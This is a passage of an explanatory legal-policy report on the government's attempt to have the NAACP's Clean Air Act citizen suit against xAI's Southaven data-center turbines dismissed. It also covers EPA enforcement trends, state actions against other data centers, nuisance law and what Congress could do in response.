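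The express exemptions also make an implied one less plausible. Congress considered national security, decided which sources and rules it could affect, and attached time limits and usually a duty to report. A general power to end citizen suits would let the government avoid those restrictions. A contractor could escape a permit rule permanently after one Justice Department motion, even though an Air Force base would need a presidential finding every year to do the same.

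Section 110(i) of the Clean Air Act forbids states and EPA to modify a state implementation plan's requirements for an individual stationary source except in a few listed ways. The list includes an energy-emergency suspension and a federal-facility exemption, but no general exception for national security.

The Supreme Court drew a similar inference in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952). President Truman had seized the country's steel mills during the Korean War to prevent a strike, arguing that the military needed steel for weapons. The Court ruled against him 6–3. Several justices stressed that Congress had provided other ways to handle such disputes and had declined to authorize seizures like this one. However, seizing private property is a much more drastic step than asking a judge to dismiss a lawsuit.

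The government answers that enforcement discretion is separate from exemption. An exemption makes conduct legal, while a decision not to enforce leaves it illegal but unpunished. On this view, the Justice Department did not need to meet the conditions for an exemption because it never asked for one, and dropping a lawsuit does not modify any requirement in Mississippi's plan. Mississippi and xAI also maintain that the turbines never needed permits, which would be an innocent reason for not seeking an exemption.

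The distinction works well for the government's own cases but badly for the NAACP's. If the government could permanently end every suit like the NAACP's, xAI would have nearly all the benefits of an exemption. The written exemptions are therefore a good reason to infer that the government has no implied power to dismiss such suits, but that inference does not rebut the constitutional claim that Congress had no right to restrict the president.

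It also does not prevent Brown from considering national security when she chooses a remedy. In *Romero-Barcelo*, the Vieques case, the president could have exempted the Navy under the Clean Water Act but had not. The Supreme Court reasoned that the exemption served "a different and complementary purpose", to let federal agencies avoid compliance in extraordinary circumstances, and did not remove a judge's discretion over how to achieve compliance.

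## Who could enforce the law against data centers if citizens could not?

If the government could end any citizen suit, state regulators would become the main check on data centers' power plants. EPA has told its staff to avoid shutting down power generation, and the federal government now takes very few polluters to court. Neighbors could still sue for nuisance under state law, but they would have to prove that the pollution harmed them, which is harder than proving that a plant lacks a permit.

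### EPA's policy on energy and AI

In February 2025, EPA administrator Lee Zeldin announced the "Powering the Great American Comeback" initiative. Its five priorities include making the United States "the Artificial Intelligence Capital of the World" as well as clean air, land and water. EPA therefore now promotes the AI industry while also being responsible for enforcing environmental law at the industry's power plants.

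Five weeks later, Hall (2025), the agency's acting enforcement chief, turned these priorities into instructions in *Implementing National Enforcement and Compliance Initiatives Consistently with Executive Orders*. He told staff that enforcement "shall not shut down" any stage of energy production or power generation unless there is an imminent and substantial threat to human health or a statute or regulation expressly requires a shutdown. Staff need approval from the head of enforcement before proposing any order that would significantly disrupt a power plant.

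The Southaven plant generates power, so these instructions cover it. EPA could still fine xAI or require catalysts under them. EPA staff could also argue that the second exception applies, because the Clean Air Act says the agency "shall" take necessary measures to prevent construction of a major plant that violates the deterioration program. But courts rarely force an agency to bring a case, even when Congress uses the word "shall".

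The memorandum of 5 December 2025, which the June motion cites, makes a federal case against xAI even less likely. In that memorandum, *Reinforcing a “Compliance First” Orientation for Compliance Assurance and Civil Enforcement Activities*, Hall's successor, Pritzlaff (2025), told staff to find the fastest and cheapest way to get a company to comply, to defer to states in most cases, and to find a violation only where it is "clear and unambiguous". If a company disputes how EPA reads a rule, staff must refer the question to more senior officials. xAI could easily raise such a dispute, since Mississippi agrees with its reading.

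Pritzlaff did write that serious, blatant, or knowing and repeated violations may call for immediate formal enforcement, and that staff must take account of current litigation over the rule in question. Brown's 30 October order is therefore a reason for EPA to look at Southaven again. But Pritzlaff also wrote that EPA must "act swiftly to limit" citizen suits that use "abusive litigation tactics" to influence policy. The Justice Department filed the June motion six months later.

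Because both memoranda are internal guidance, a new administration could withdraw them at once. The government normally has five years to seek civil penalties, so the administration taking office in January 2029 could still sue over turbines that arrived in August 2025. The dismissal the government requested in June might have made that harder, because the United States would have been a plaintiff in a case that ended with prejudice.

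### How many polluters the federal government takes to court

EPA says its enforcement has become stronger. Its *Enforcement and Compliance Assurance Annual Results Report* (2026) counts 2,127 civil cases concluded in the fiscal year that ended in September 2025, the most in nine years. Only 49 of them were court cases, down from 115 in 2021 and the fewest in the ten years the report covers. EPA settled the other 98% through its own administrative orders and penalties.

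Administrative cases can work well for small violations, but large penalties and contested shutdowns usually require a court. Many of the recent cases also did not involve power plants. More than 300 concerned inventories of water pipes that may contain lead. One settlement with the truck maker Hino Motors, which had imported engines with falsified emissions data, accounted for 69% of the year's civil penalties.

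New lawsuits have fallen even faster than concluded ones. *Environmental Enforcement Plummets in the First Year of Trump's Second Term*, a study by the advocacy group Environmental Integrity Project, found that the Justice Department filed only 16 civil suits for EPA in the year after the January 2025 inauguration. The table combines the study's figures with those from Reilly (2026) in *Watchdog*. The 2013 number of suits is calculated from the percentage decline the group reported.

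| First year of the presidential term | Civil suits filed for EPA | Civil suits settled |
|---|---|---|
| Obama's second term, 2013 | About 120 | 186 |
| Trump's first term, 2017 | 86 | 115 |
| Biden's term, 2021 | 67 | 112 |
| Trump's second term, 2025 | 16 | 40 |

The two sets of figures are compatible because EPA counts finished cases of every kind, while the advocacy group counts only new lawsuits. New lawsuits are the better guide to whether EPA would sue a data center. EPA's total also includes work from before Trump took office, which was 112 days into the fiscal year according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Despite What This EPA Says, Enforcement under Trump Has Dropped*.

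The Environmental Integrity Project found that EPA listed nearly 700 industrial plants with "high priority" air violations in January 2026, and that only 12% of them had faced any enforcement action in the previous year. It gave no comparable percentage for earlier years, so this does not show a decline. Bloomberg Government's *EPA Touts Environmental Enforcement It Says Surpasses Biden* reported that Hall has since said EPA will concentrate more on illegal imports, partly because states cannot police the border. That would leave more of the enforcement against power plants to the states.

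### What states can do, and why Mississippi did nothing

A state can enforce its air rules without federal approval. The citizen-suit section preserves the right of state and local authorities to bring enforcement cases in their own courts under their own laws. States may also set stricter limits for stationary sources than EPA does. A federal veto over citizen suits would not affect these powers.

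The government's constitutional theory would probably still allow states to enforce the law. In the June motion, the U.S. Department of Justice wrote that the federal government had relied on state officers, with the states' consent, since its founding. The department called private enforcement "different in kind" because it lacked that history.

Mississippi declined to act because it had decided that mobile, temporary turbines needed no permits. A Justice Department spokesperson told Insurance Journal that neither the department nor EPA had made that decision, although the department relied on it in the June motion. If EPA defers to a state and the state grants an exemption, a company can operate for years without any federal official deciding whether it needs a permit. Mississippi is also unlikely to reverse its position on xAI, because it agreed in July that the company had broken no state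 permit rule.

New Jersey regulators reached the opposite conclusion about a similar plant. DataOne had installed 62 gas generators at its Vineland data center, which is meant to supply Microsoft with computing power. State inspectors saw them on 29 July 2026, and on 22 September the state fined the company $1.07 million for operating them without permits. The fine was the largest New Jersey had ever imposed on a data center, according to *NJ fines data center $1 million for illegally powering facility* (Hayes, 2026). *New Jersey Fines Vineland Data Center $1.07 Million for Air Pollution Violations* (2026) reported that the state acted under its own Air Pollution Control Act. The federal government therefore had no citizen suit to block.

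DataOne, like xAI, called its generators temporary. It disagreed with New Jersey's ruling but said it would apply for permits while it moved to fuel cells. The state gave it 45 days to get the permits or stop, and let the generators run in the meantime. *New Jersey says DataOne's 62 generators are illegal* (Simon, 2026) quotes Bruce Buckheit, a former head of air enforcement at EPA, who said he suspected the company was "breathing a sigh of relief". The fine was about what federal law allows for nine days of a single violation. It is tiny beside the $17 billion deal that the data center serves, but the order to get permits or shut down is a more serious threat.

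Georgia intervened earlier in construction. In July 2026, its environmental agency ordered a halt to construction of the state's first "pop-up" power plant for a data center because the plant had no permit (Kann, 2026, *Georgia agency orders data center's 'pop-up' power plant to halt construction*). Serverfarm, the data center's developer, told the Atlanta Journal-Constitution that it had consulted the authorities at every step and had not run its backup generators.

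Private groups helped start the Georgia case. The Southern Environmental Law Center sent the agency a letter with aerial photographs of the engines and asked it to halt the work and impose penalties, according to WABE's *Atlanta area data center, power plant accused of building generators without permit*. In New Jersey, the news outlet Floodlight flew a thermal drone past the site in August and found 45 generators running, weeks after the inspection but before the fine. People could still collect and publish such evidence if they lost the right to sue. They could also object to permits, as groups have done in North Carolina, where Amazon and Duke Energy want to divide 649 diesel generators at one data center between two permits for minor sources. Rives and Bennett (2026) reported that the groups want regulators to treat the generators as one major source. But the decision belongs to the regulators,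 who may be reluctant to refuse a permit in a state that wants the investment.

In September, environmental groups sued over the gas plants for two data center campuses in San Antonio, according to the Environmental Integrity Project's *Environmental Groups Sue Illegal Data Center Power Plant Projects in San Antonio* (2026). Law360's *AI Data Centers Accused Of Skirting Enviro Permits In Texas* reports that the groups accuse the developers, Vantage and VoltaGrid, of using fast-track permits reserved for minor polluters. If the government's theory prevailed, the administration could end this suit by objecting to it, and a federal court might never decide whether the permits were adequate.

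### States and cities as plaintiffs

States and cities can bring citizen suits because the Clean Air Act's definition of a "person" includes both. This matters most when the pollution comes from a place they cannot regulate. Memphis, for example, could sue xAI in Mississippi over the same missing permits as the NAACP, if it could show an injury of its own.

A federal veto would probably stop a suit by Memphis as well. The government has a right to intervene in any citizen suit, including those brought by public officials. If that right included a right to dismiss, the government could dismiss a mayor's suit as well as a neighborhood group's. The Article II argument might be weaker against a city or state, since the Justice Department accepts that states have a traditional role in enforcing federal law. But the department could reply that this role covers plants within a state's borders, under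 a plan that EPA supervises, and not lawsuits against plants elsewhere.

A veto should not affect citizen suits against EPA itself. The act lets EPA's administrator intervene "if not a party", and an administrator who is already the defendant cannot join as a plaintiff and dismiss the case. States could therefore still sue EPA for neglecting a mandatory duty, but they could not sue to make it prosecute xAI.

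### What Tennessee and Memphis could do

Tennessee and Memphis have no permit power over turbines in Mississippi, but Section 126 of the Clean Air Act lets a state or local government ask EPA to find that a plant across the border contributes significantly to another state's failure to meet an air standard, or interferes with that state's ability to keep meeting one. EPA must hold a hearing and answer within 60 days, though it can extend that deadline. If EPA agrees, the plant must close within three months unless EPA sets limits and a timetable of up to three years.

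New Jersey used this section against a coal plant across the Delaware River in Pennsylvania. In 2011, EPA found that the plant was causing illegal levels of sulfur dioxide in New Jersey and ordered it to cut those emissions by 81% within three years. A federal appeals court upheld the order in 2013.

Memphis would have a harder case. Sulfur dioxide from a coal stack can be traced fairly directly, but ozone forms in the air from pollutants that come from many sources, including traffic. Local monitors have recorded ozone above the federal standard, which would give the city some evidence, but it would also have to show how much the turbines contribute. EPA would decide. Tennessee or Memphis could appeal a refusal, but most of the temporary turbines would be gone before a court ruled, so a petition makes more sense against the 41 permanent ones.

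States once had a more direct remedy under federal common law, which judges make without a statute. In 1907, the Supreme Court used it to hold that Georgia could stop sulfur fumes from copper smelters in Tennessee from damaging its forests and crops. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), however, the Court held that the Clean Air Act had displaced such claims over greenhouse gases, and the same reasoning probably applies to the pollutants at Southaven.

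Tennessee could instead sue for public nuisance under state law, but the law would have to be Mississippi's. North Carolina once sued the Tennessee Valley Authority over smoke from coal plants, and a judge ordered new controls at four plants in Tennessee and Alabama. The Fourth Circuit reversed the order in 2010, holding that the judge had in effect applied North Carolina's standards to plants that other states had permitted. The temporary turbines at Southaven have no permits, which improves Tennessee's position, although xAI would point out that Mississippi's regulators expressly allowed them.

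### Neighbors' nuisance claims

A private nuisance is a substantial and unreasonable interference with someone's use of their property. The Clean Air Act preserves people's rights under common law. In *Merrick v. Diageo* (2015), neighbors of Diageo's whiskey warehouses in Louisville, Kentucky, said that alcohol evaporating from the barrels fed a black fungus that spread over their homes and cars. Diageo argued that the act barred their claims under Kentucky law. The Sixth Circuit disagreed and let the case continue, without deciding whether the company was liable.

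The Third Circuit had reached the same conclusion in 2013, in a case about a coal plant in Pennsylvania. Neither decision binds courts in Mississippi, but both rest on the text of the Clean Air Act, which applies nationwide. The Justice Department cited *Merrick* in the June motion, though only for its comparison of that act with the Clean Water Act.

| | Permit case under the Clean Air Act | Private nuisance case |
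|---|---|---|
| What must the plaintiff prove? | The plant needed a permit and had none, and the plaintiff has a real injury or faces one | The plant substantially and unreasonably interfered with the plaintiff's property |
| Does a valid permit protect the company? | Usually, if it obeys the permit | Not necessarily |
| Who gets the money? | Mostly the US Treasury | The neighbors |
| What can a judge order? | Compliance, including a shutdown until the company has a permit | Less pollution or noise, or a shutdown, after weighing the costs |
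| Could the government end the case under its June theory? | Yes | No |

The last row follows from the government's concession that suits to compensate injured people usually raise no Article II problem. A nuisance suit also enforces state rather than federal law. The government's right to intervene under the Clean Air Act would not apply, so it would need another reason to enter the case.

xAI could still raise its military work. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court shielded military contractors from some state claims over equipment that they had built to reasonably precise government specifications. The case was about a helicopter's escape hatch. Nothing in the June motion suggests that the Pentagon specified how xAI should power Colossus 2, so this defense looks weak.

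Proof would be a more serious problem. A homeowner in Southaven would need evidence that the turbines, and not a highway or another factory, had caused the harm, which is difficult for an illness with many possible causes. Noise is easier to prove, because a resident can measure it at a bedroom window and compare readings with the turbines on and off. In October 2024, residents near Granbury, Texas, brought a nuisance suit over noise from a bitcoin mine, which, like a data center, is a large building full of computers and cooling equipment. They asked for a court order, and their case did not depend on an air permit.

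A judge who finds a nuisance may still let it continue if the owner pays damages. In *Boomer v. Atlantic Cement* (1970), New York's highest court found that a cement plant's dirt and vibrations were harming its neighbors. Closing the plant would have sacrificed over 300 jobs and an investment of more than $45 million, while the neighbors' permanent losses came to $185,000. The court let the plant keep running if it paid them for those losses. A similar comparison would strongly favor a data center worth billions of dollars, especially if the judge considered its military customers. Nuisance law would probably give xAI's closest neighbors some compensation, but it would be a poor substitute for requiring pollution controls before a plant starts.

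### Easing the permit rules instead

The administration can also help data centers by changing the rules. This would protect them from citizens and states more thoroughly than a veto over lawsuits, because nobody can sue a turbine's owner for operating without a permit if the turbine doesn't need one.

An executive order in July 2025 directed EPA to develop or modify regulations under the Clean Air Act and other laws to speed up permits for large data centers and the equipment that powers them. In September 2025, EPA said that companies could start building before they had an air permit, as long as they built only the parts of a project that emit no pollution. It planned to write this into its regulations in 2026. A company could put up a data center's walls while regulators were still reviewing the permit for its turbines. This would save time, but it would not have let xAI install or run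 its turbines without a permit.

EPA also created a website on air permits for data centers. The law firm Croke Fairchild's *Client Alert* (2026) describes it as a collection of existing guidance. The site may help companies find the rules but does not relax them. By contrast, treating large data center generators as mobile sources, an idea EPA's air policy chief raised in March, could remove the permit requirement that the NAACP is trying to enforce.

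There is a reasonable case for faster permits. Coleman (2026), in *Powering Data Centers and the Permitting Problem*, argues that energy projects need so many approvals that any one court or official can stop them. A faster permit would still require pollution controls and a chance for the public to comment, while an exemption might require neither.

Rulemaking also has safeguards that the June motion would have avoided. EPA must publish a proposal, answer comments and defend the final rule in court. Since 2024, judges have had to interpret ambiguous laws without deferring to the agency, so EPA would have to persuade them that a power plant on trailers fits the act's definition of a nonroad engine. Each state's existing plan would remain in force until the state changed it and EPA approved the change.

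Calling the generators mobile could also restrict the states. The Clean Air Act lets states set their own emission standards for stationary sources, but it largely reserves standards for nonroad engines to EPA and California, whose standards other states may copy. States can still regulate how nonroad engines are used, for example by limiting their hours. New Jersey might keep some control over a fleet like DataOne's this way, but it would have more trouble requiring the company to install particular pollution controls.

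## Could the argument shield AI data centers in general?

A rule that classed generators as mobile would relax the law for every data center that used them. The argument in the June motion applies to one lawsuit at a time, but the government could use it for any data center it wanted to protect, whether or not the military was a customer. The argument would stop only citizen suits, so it would not exempt AI infrastructure entirely from pollution law. States and neighbors could still hold data centers accountable. Its effect would be greatest where a state sides with the company, as Mississippi does at Southaven.

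### What critics have warned

The day after the June motion, Stan (2026) wrote in *xAI's polluting turbines are 'vital' to war, DOJ argues* (The Next Web) that it was unusual for the government to defend a private company against an environmental claim. Stan considered it new to treat a private data center as a strategic asset, but did not predict there that AI infrastructure could escape pollution law. In a follow-up on 1 November, Stan noted that SpaceX had not commented publicly on Brown's refusal to dismiss the case.

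In *Trump DOJ Asks Court for Executive Veto Over Citizen Clean Air Lawsuits* (2026), the Environmental Protection Network, a group of more than 750 former EPA staff, accused the administration of trying to put data centers above clean air laws. It cited EPA's efforts to speed up permits for data centers and weaken pollution standards for coal and gas power plants. These policies show that the administration wants to help AI companies, but its legal theory does not limit the benefit to them.

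The group also compared Southaven with places where officials had accepted pollution for the sake of defense. One was the Santa Susana Field Laboratory in California, where rocket engine tests and defense research left chemical contamination that still needs cleaning up. The comparison is a fair warning of how such reasoning can go wrong, but the work at Santa Susana directly caused the pollution, while it is unclear how much of the electricity from Southaven serves the military at all.

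Other critics were more worried about political influence. Earthjustice's *Trump Administration Attempts Massive Power Grab in Defense of Musk’s Company, xAI* warned that polluters could pay or do favors to avoid complying with the law. Reinoehl pointed out in *Trump’s DOJ Attempts to Erode Another Pillar of Citizens’ Involvement*, written for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that Musk had given $250 million to help elect Trump in 2024, and concluded that the administration was shielding its donors' companies. Reinoehl offered no evidence that the donation led to the motion.

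The law firm Beveridge & Diamond concluded that a victory would give the government a powerful way to seek dismissal of citizen suits that conflict with federal priorities, a state's regulatory judgments, national security or the public interest. The public interest could cover almost any case. The firm defends companies against citizen suits, so it has no obvious reason to exaggerate the threat to plaintiffs.

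The power would affect a lot of litigation. Citizens have brought more than 2,000 environmental suits in about five decades, according to the Sabin Center's *The End of Citizen Suits for Environmental Protection?*, which summarizes an article by Wake Forest law professor Sarah Morath. Columbia environmental law professor Michael Gerrard told CNN, in a report carried by the Texas television station KVIA, that the consequences could be much broader than the xAI case.

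### Reasons for less concern

Justice Department spokesperson Matthew Nies told Insurance Journal that the government exercises enforcement discretion every day "without favoritism for any individual or company". Judges rarely review such decisions, so the government could favor a company even without a veto over citizen suits.

A veto would make that risk more serious, because people harmed by a favor to a polluter could no longer sue the polluter themselves. If judges may not examine the department's reasons, as it claims, a court could not test Nies's assurance either. xAI's general counsel, James Burnham, thanked the department on social media for its support. Burnham held senior posts in the department and the White House during Trump's first term, and was later legal chief of the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Musk led. That history is a good reason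 to let someone outside the executive branch question the department's decisions, though it is not evidence of improper influence.

Coleman, a law professor at the University of Minnesota, thinks the motion is very narrow. He writes that it could clear "one small roadblock", but large energy projects need dozens of approvals and can lose any of them. An interstate power line needs the consent of every state it crosses. More than 80% of proposed renewable energy projects drop out before they get permission to connect to the grid.

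He also argues that presidents can stop projects more easily than they can complete them. President Obama blocked the Keystone XL oil pipeline but failed to get high-speed rail built. A power to dismiss citizen suits would help a president protect a favored project from those suits, but the project would still need a grid connection, local land-use approval and any missing power lines.

Coleman is right about the grid as a whole, but the obstacle is much larger for a data center that builds its own gas plant. A company that does this avoids much of the wait for a grid connection, so the air permit becomes one of the main approvals it still needs. According to Electrek, xAI's parent company, SpaceX, told investors that it planned to buy another $2.8 billion of gas turbines over three years, including at least $2 billion of "mobile" units.

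### Four cases

A national security argument could help a data center in two ways. Under the dismissal theory, a judge must end a citizen suit if the government objects to it. Under balancing, the case continues, and the judge weighs the harm of a shutdown, including any harm to the military, against the harm of the pollution.

The following hypothetical cases show how far each would go. In all of them, the data center runs a large gas plant without the permits it needs.

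| Who sues, and whom? | Could the government end the case by objecting? | Could national security influence an injunction? |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens sue a data center that serves a model the military uses | Yes | Yes, if evidence shows that a shutdown would harm military work |
| Citizens sue a data center with no military work | Yes | No, although other harms to the public would count |
| A state sues the military's supplier in state court | No | Yes, but the state can argue that the public interest favors enforcement |
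| Neighbors sue the military's supplier for nuisance | No | Yes, and the judge might order payment instead of a shutdown |

The government describes Colossus 2 as **a data center that serves a model the military uses**. Under the dismissal theory, the suit would end regardless of the strength of the evidence, whether the data center handled every military request for the model or one in a million.

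When a court balances national security against environmental harm, it would be crucial how much of a data center's work is military and whether that work can be separated from the rest. If military work used 2% of the electricity and ran on separate machines, a judge could exempt the power for those machines and restrict the rest. A company could not then protect an entire commercial data center by moving a small military job into it. The case for leaving more of the site's turbines running would be stronger if the military work used most of the site or if the company could not separate it from other work.

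The government could just as easily end a citizen suit against a data center that does no military work, such as one that runs a chatbot for online shoppers, because the dismissal theory requires no particular reason. If the administration wanted to give one, it could reuse much of the June motion, in which the U.S. Department of Justice argued that the NAACP's claims threatened AI innovation and "the energy needed to power it". That reason applies to a shopping chatbot almost as well as to Grok.

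Such a general reason would carry much less weight when the judge balances the competing interests, because it does not show that switching off one group of turbines would harm national security. The judge would still consider people who depended on the data center, such as patients at a hospital that kept its records there, but the company could not rely on the military's needs.

The dismissal theory would protect an oil refinery or a pig farm just as well as an AI data center. Data centers are among the most likely to benefit, though, because the current administration wants more of them.

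**A military supplier sued by its state.** The dismissal theory would not apply to a case that a state brings under its own law, as New Jersey did against DataOne. A cautious state would therefore have a reason to do this rather than bring a citizen suit in federal court.

The federal government might argue instead that a state may not interfere with its suppliers. In *United States v. Washington* (2022), the Supreme Court struck down a state law that made it easier for federal contractors' employees at one nuclear site to claim workers' compensation, because the law singled out the federal government and its contractors. A rule that requires permits for every large gas plant doesn't single them out. Earthjustice similarly says that companies with federal contracts must obey the law like everyone else.

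The company could still ask a state judge to consider the military's needs before ordering a shutdown. The judge would apply the state's rules on injunctions, and the state could also claim to represent the public interest. Some regulators can order work to stop without going to a judge, as Georgia's did at another data center's power plant. In that case, the Pentagon might do better to ask the state for time to move military work elsewhere than to argue that the company should need no permit.

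The dismissal theory also would not apply if neighbors sued a military supplier for nuisance under state law. A company that acts under a federal agency's direction can sometimes move such a case to federal court, but the judge there would normally still apply the state's nuisance law.

National security could lead a judge to order payment instead of a shutdown, especially if the military had no quick substitute. The neighbors would get money but would still breathe the exhaust. Their suit would also do little for people living farther away, who could not easily prove that the turbines had harmed them in particular.

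The dismissal theory would thus matter most in states that do not enforce the law themselves. Laura Thoms, Earthjustice's director of enforcement, made a similar prediction in *Waiting 26 years 'for this shoe to drop'* (Phillis, 2026), an Associated Press report published by Fortune. She said people in states with strong protections might be fine without citizen suits, but other areas would become "sacrifice zones". Thoms represents the NAACP and has an interest in the outcome. But her prediction is plausible, because New Jersey fined a company for running generators without permits, while Mississippi agreed that xAI needed none.

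### Which AI companies work for the military?

Many of the largest AI companies could present themselves as military suppliers. Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI won Pentagon awards in 2025. In December 2022, the Pentagon chose Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle for a cloud computing program worth up to $9 billion. Together, these companies own or rent a large share of the country's biggest data centers.

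A contract alone would not help much in balancing. It shows that the Pentagon wants a company's services, but not which data center provides them or whether another could take over. Cloud companies usually spread their work over many sites, so Microsoft could not use one Pentagon contract to prove that every building it rents is essential military infrastructure. The companies that own those buildings would have an even weaker claim, because they are connected to the military only through a tenant.

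As the Pentagon hires more companies, more of them can raise the argument, but each one becomes easier to replace, which weakens its claim. The strongest claims would come from the three providers that Stanley said were equipped for critical work on secret and top-secret networks, though even they would have to connect that work to a particular power plant.

None of this would limit the dismissal theory. A company that wanted the government to end a citizen suit would need the administration's support more than a military contract. The most likely candidates would be companies whose projects the president already wanted to succeed.

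### Water, waste and wildlife law

Data centers can also break other environmental laws, for example by discharging cooling water, storing diesel in tanks that leak, or clearing land where protected animals live. In a footnote to the June motion, the U.S. Department of Justice listed four other major laws with citizen-suit provisions and described those provisions as "similar" to the Clean Air Act's, to justify citing court decisions about those laws. If the department won, it could use the same similarity to argue that the ruling applies to them too.

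Beveridge & Diamond thinks the basic logic could apply, but notes that the laws differ in text and structure. Some of the differences would matter.

| Law | Who has a right to join a citizen suit? | Can citizens seek penalties for the Treasury? | How might a data center break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean Air Act | EPA's administrator | Yes | Running turbines without a permit |
| Clean Water Act | EPA's administrator | Yes | Discharging cooling water without a permit |
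| Resource Conservation and Recovery Act | EPA's administrator | Yes, for violations of waste rules and permits | Mishandling used batteries or letting fuel tanks leak |
| Superfund law on contaminated sites | The United States and the state | Yes | Ignoring cleanup requirements on contaminated land |
| Endangered Species Act | The attorney general, at the request of the responsible cabinet secretary | No | Destroying the habitat of a protected species |

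The theory would transfer most easily to water pollution, because the Clean Water Act gives EPA's administrator almost the same right to intervene and sends penalties to the Treasury. It would be harder to apply to wildlife cases, because citizens suing a company under the Endangered Species Act can ask a judge to stop the harm but cannot seek civil penalties. The government would therefore lose its best constitutional argument, that the plaintiffs are trying to collect the public's money.

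The Superfund law gives both states and the federal government a right to intervene, which creates a problem for the theory that a right to intervene includes a right to dismiss. Under that theory, a state might be able to end a citizen suit that the federal government supported. The Justice Department could answer that only the federal government has this power, because Article II concerns the president. But the power would then come mainly from the Constitution rather than from the wording of the intervention provision.

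A veto could also have blocked suits over drinking water. A citizen suit in Flint, Michigan, led to a $97 million settlement that required the state and city to replace lead-contaminated pipes and monitor tap water. Under the government's theory, an administration that thought the repairs too expensive could have tried to end the case.

The Environmental Protection Network warns that laws on civil rights, fair housing, disability access and consumer protection could also be at risk. The risk is smaller, at least from the argument about intervention. Federal law on job discrimination, for example, lets the judge decide whether the government may join a worker's case. The government would have to rely on Article II instead, and it has accepted that Congress may let people sue for personal compensation.

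### What a later administration could do

Any president could use the theory. David Uhlmann, who led EPA's enforcement office under President Biden, told Insurance Journal that any administration could try to stop citizen suits that conflicted with its "political priorities, favored industries or preferred projects". A president who supported wind power, for instance, could end a suit accusing a wind farm's owner of illegally killing protected birds. The conservative groups that now support presidential control might object to that.

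The power would be less useful against an industry that a president disliked, because it can end a lawsuit but cannot start one or prove a violation. A president hostile to AI could refuse to help data centers and let citizen suits go ahead, or use EPA's existing powers to bring enforcement cases.

The Environmental Protection Network says the theory could have stopped some of the most important environmental cases of the past 50 years, citing the record penalty against ExxonMobil. But the federal government supported the plaintiffs in that case, which weakens the example. It also supported the plaintiffs in *Laidlaw*, the Supreme Court case about penalties for mercury pollution. A veto would have mattered in those cases only if a different administration had been in office at the right time. That could easily happen, since environmental suits can last more than a decade.

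Because of this uncertainty, a company that built without permits because the president promised protection could face a new suit under the next president. Residents who took no part in the first case might be able to bring it, and the usual five-year limit on seeking civil penalties is longer than a presidential term. While the June motion was pending, Greenberg Traurig advised companies to treat a state agency's approval as important but not conclusive, which remains sensible advice after Brown's rulings.

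Before the June motion, the Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program was studying the Justice Department's unusual settlements with parties whose aims the department shared. It identified the xAI case as one in which the government might intervene to steer the outcome in favor of a friendly company. A judge usually has some role in a settlement but would have almost none under the dismissal theory.

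### Has anyone used the argument since June?

The Harvard program described the June motion as the first time the United States had joined a citizen suit against a private defendant to argue that the court must dismiss it. The government does not appear to have tried this a second time. In its 23 October claim against the NAACP, it pursues the same goal and, as Moltzen reported, cites the same statements from Stanley and Governor Reeves.

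Other defendants are attacking citizen suits without mentioning national security. Phillis counted four pending federal challenges in August, including one filed the week before, and described a security argument only in xAI's case. In Tennessee, the Pacific Legal Foundation represents Springfield, a town of about 19,000 people accused of letting too much sewage flow into a creek. The group Tennessee Riverkeeper brought that suit, its 31st under the Clean Water Act since 2010. The foundation says that private activists have repeatedly forced others to pay to defend themselves, and that the government would be more accountable to the public.

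In a case about sewage, Springfield's lawyers rely on much the same constitutional theory as xAI. If they win, data centers could benefit from a precedent that has nothing to do with the military. David Adelman, a law professor at the University of Texas, told the Associated Press that he would once have given such challenges almost no chance, but that a victory was "not implausible" with the current Supreme Court.

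The administration has also used national security arguments outside court and beyond AI. In July, the president again cited national security to exempt more chemical plants from limits on hazardous pollutants, using a power Congress had granted.

Brown's rulings probably make another dismissal request less attractive for now, though an appeal could change that. Greenberg Traurig expected that even a limited victory for the Justice Department might encourage it to intervene in similar cases, particularly where EPA had accepted a company's view that it needed no permit. A data center that already had its state's approval would be a natural candidate for such intervention.

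### Has Congress responded?

Congress appears not to have responded to the June motion by early December 2026, although individual members may have objected without press coverage. The closest thing to a congressional answer is still the 1990 rejection of an amendment that would have let EPA end citizens' claims for penalties.

The government did not have to tell Congress that it was seeking to dismiss the NAACP's case. If the president had instead exempted the Southaven plant from the limits on hazardous pollutants, the law would have required a report to Congress. Congress could require the Justice Department to report each attempt to end a citizen suit and explain the reasons for it. This requirement would be easier to defend against an Article II objection than a ban on such dismissals, because it would not stop them. It would also let the public see whether the government kept helping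 the same companies.

Congress could instead give the government a limited power to dismiss citizen suits, with notice to the plaintiffs and a hearing before a judge, as the False Claims Act does for whistleblower cases. The government could then raise a real security emergency without claiming control over every citizen suit. Environmental groups would probably oppose this, since courts usually grant the government's requests to dismiss under the False Claims Act.

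Either change might become part of a broader bill on permits for energy projects. Coleman thinks such a bill would need support from both parties. He expects the hardest negotiations to be over lawsuits, which environmental groups use to enforce the law and which developers blame for delaying construction.
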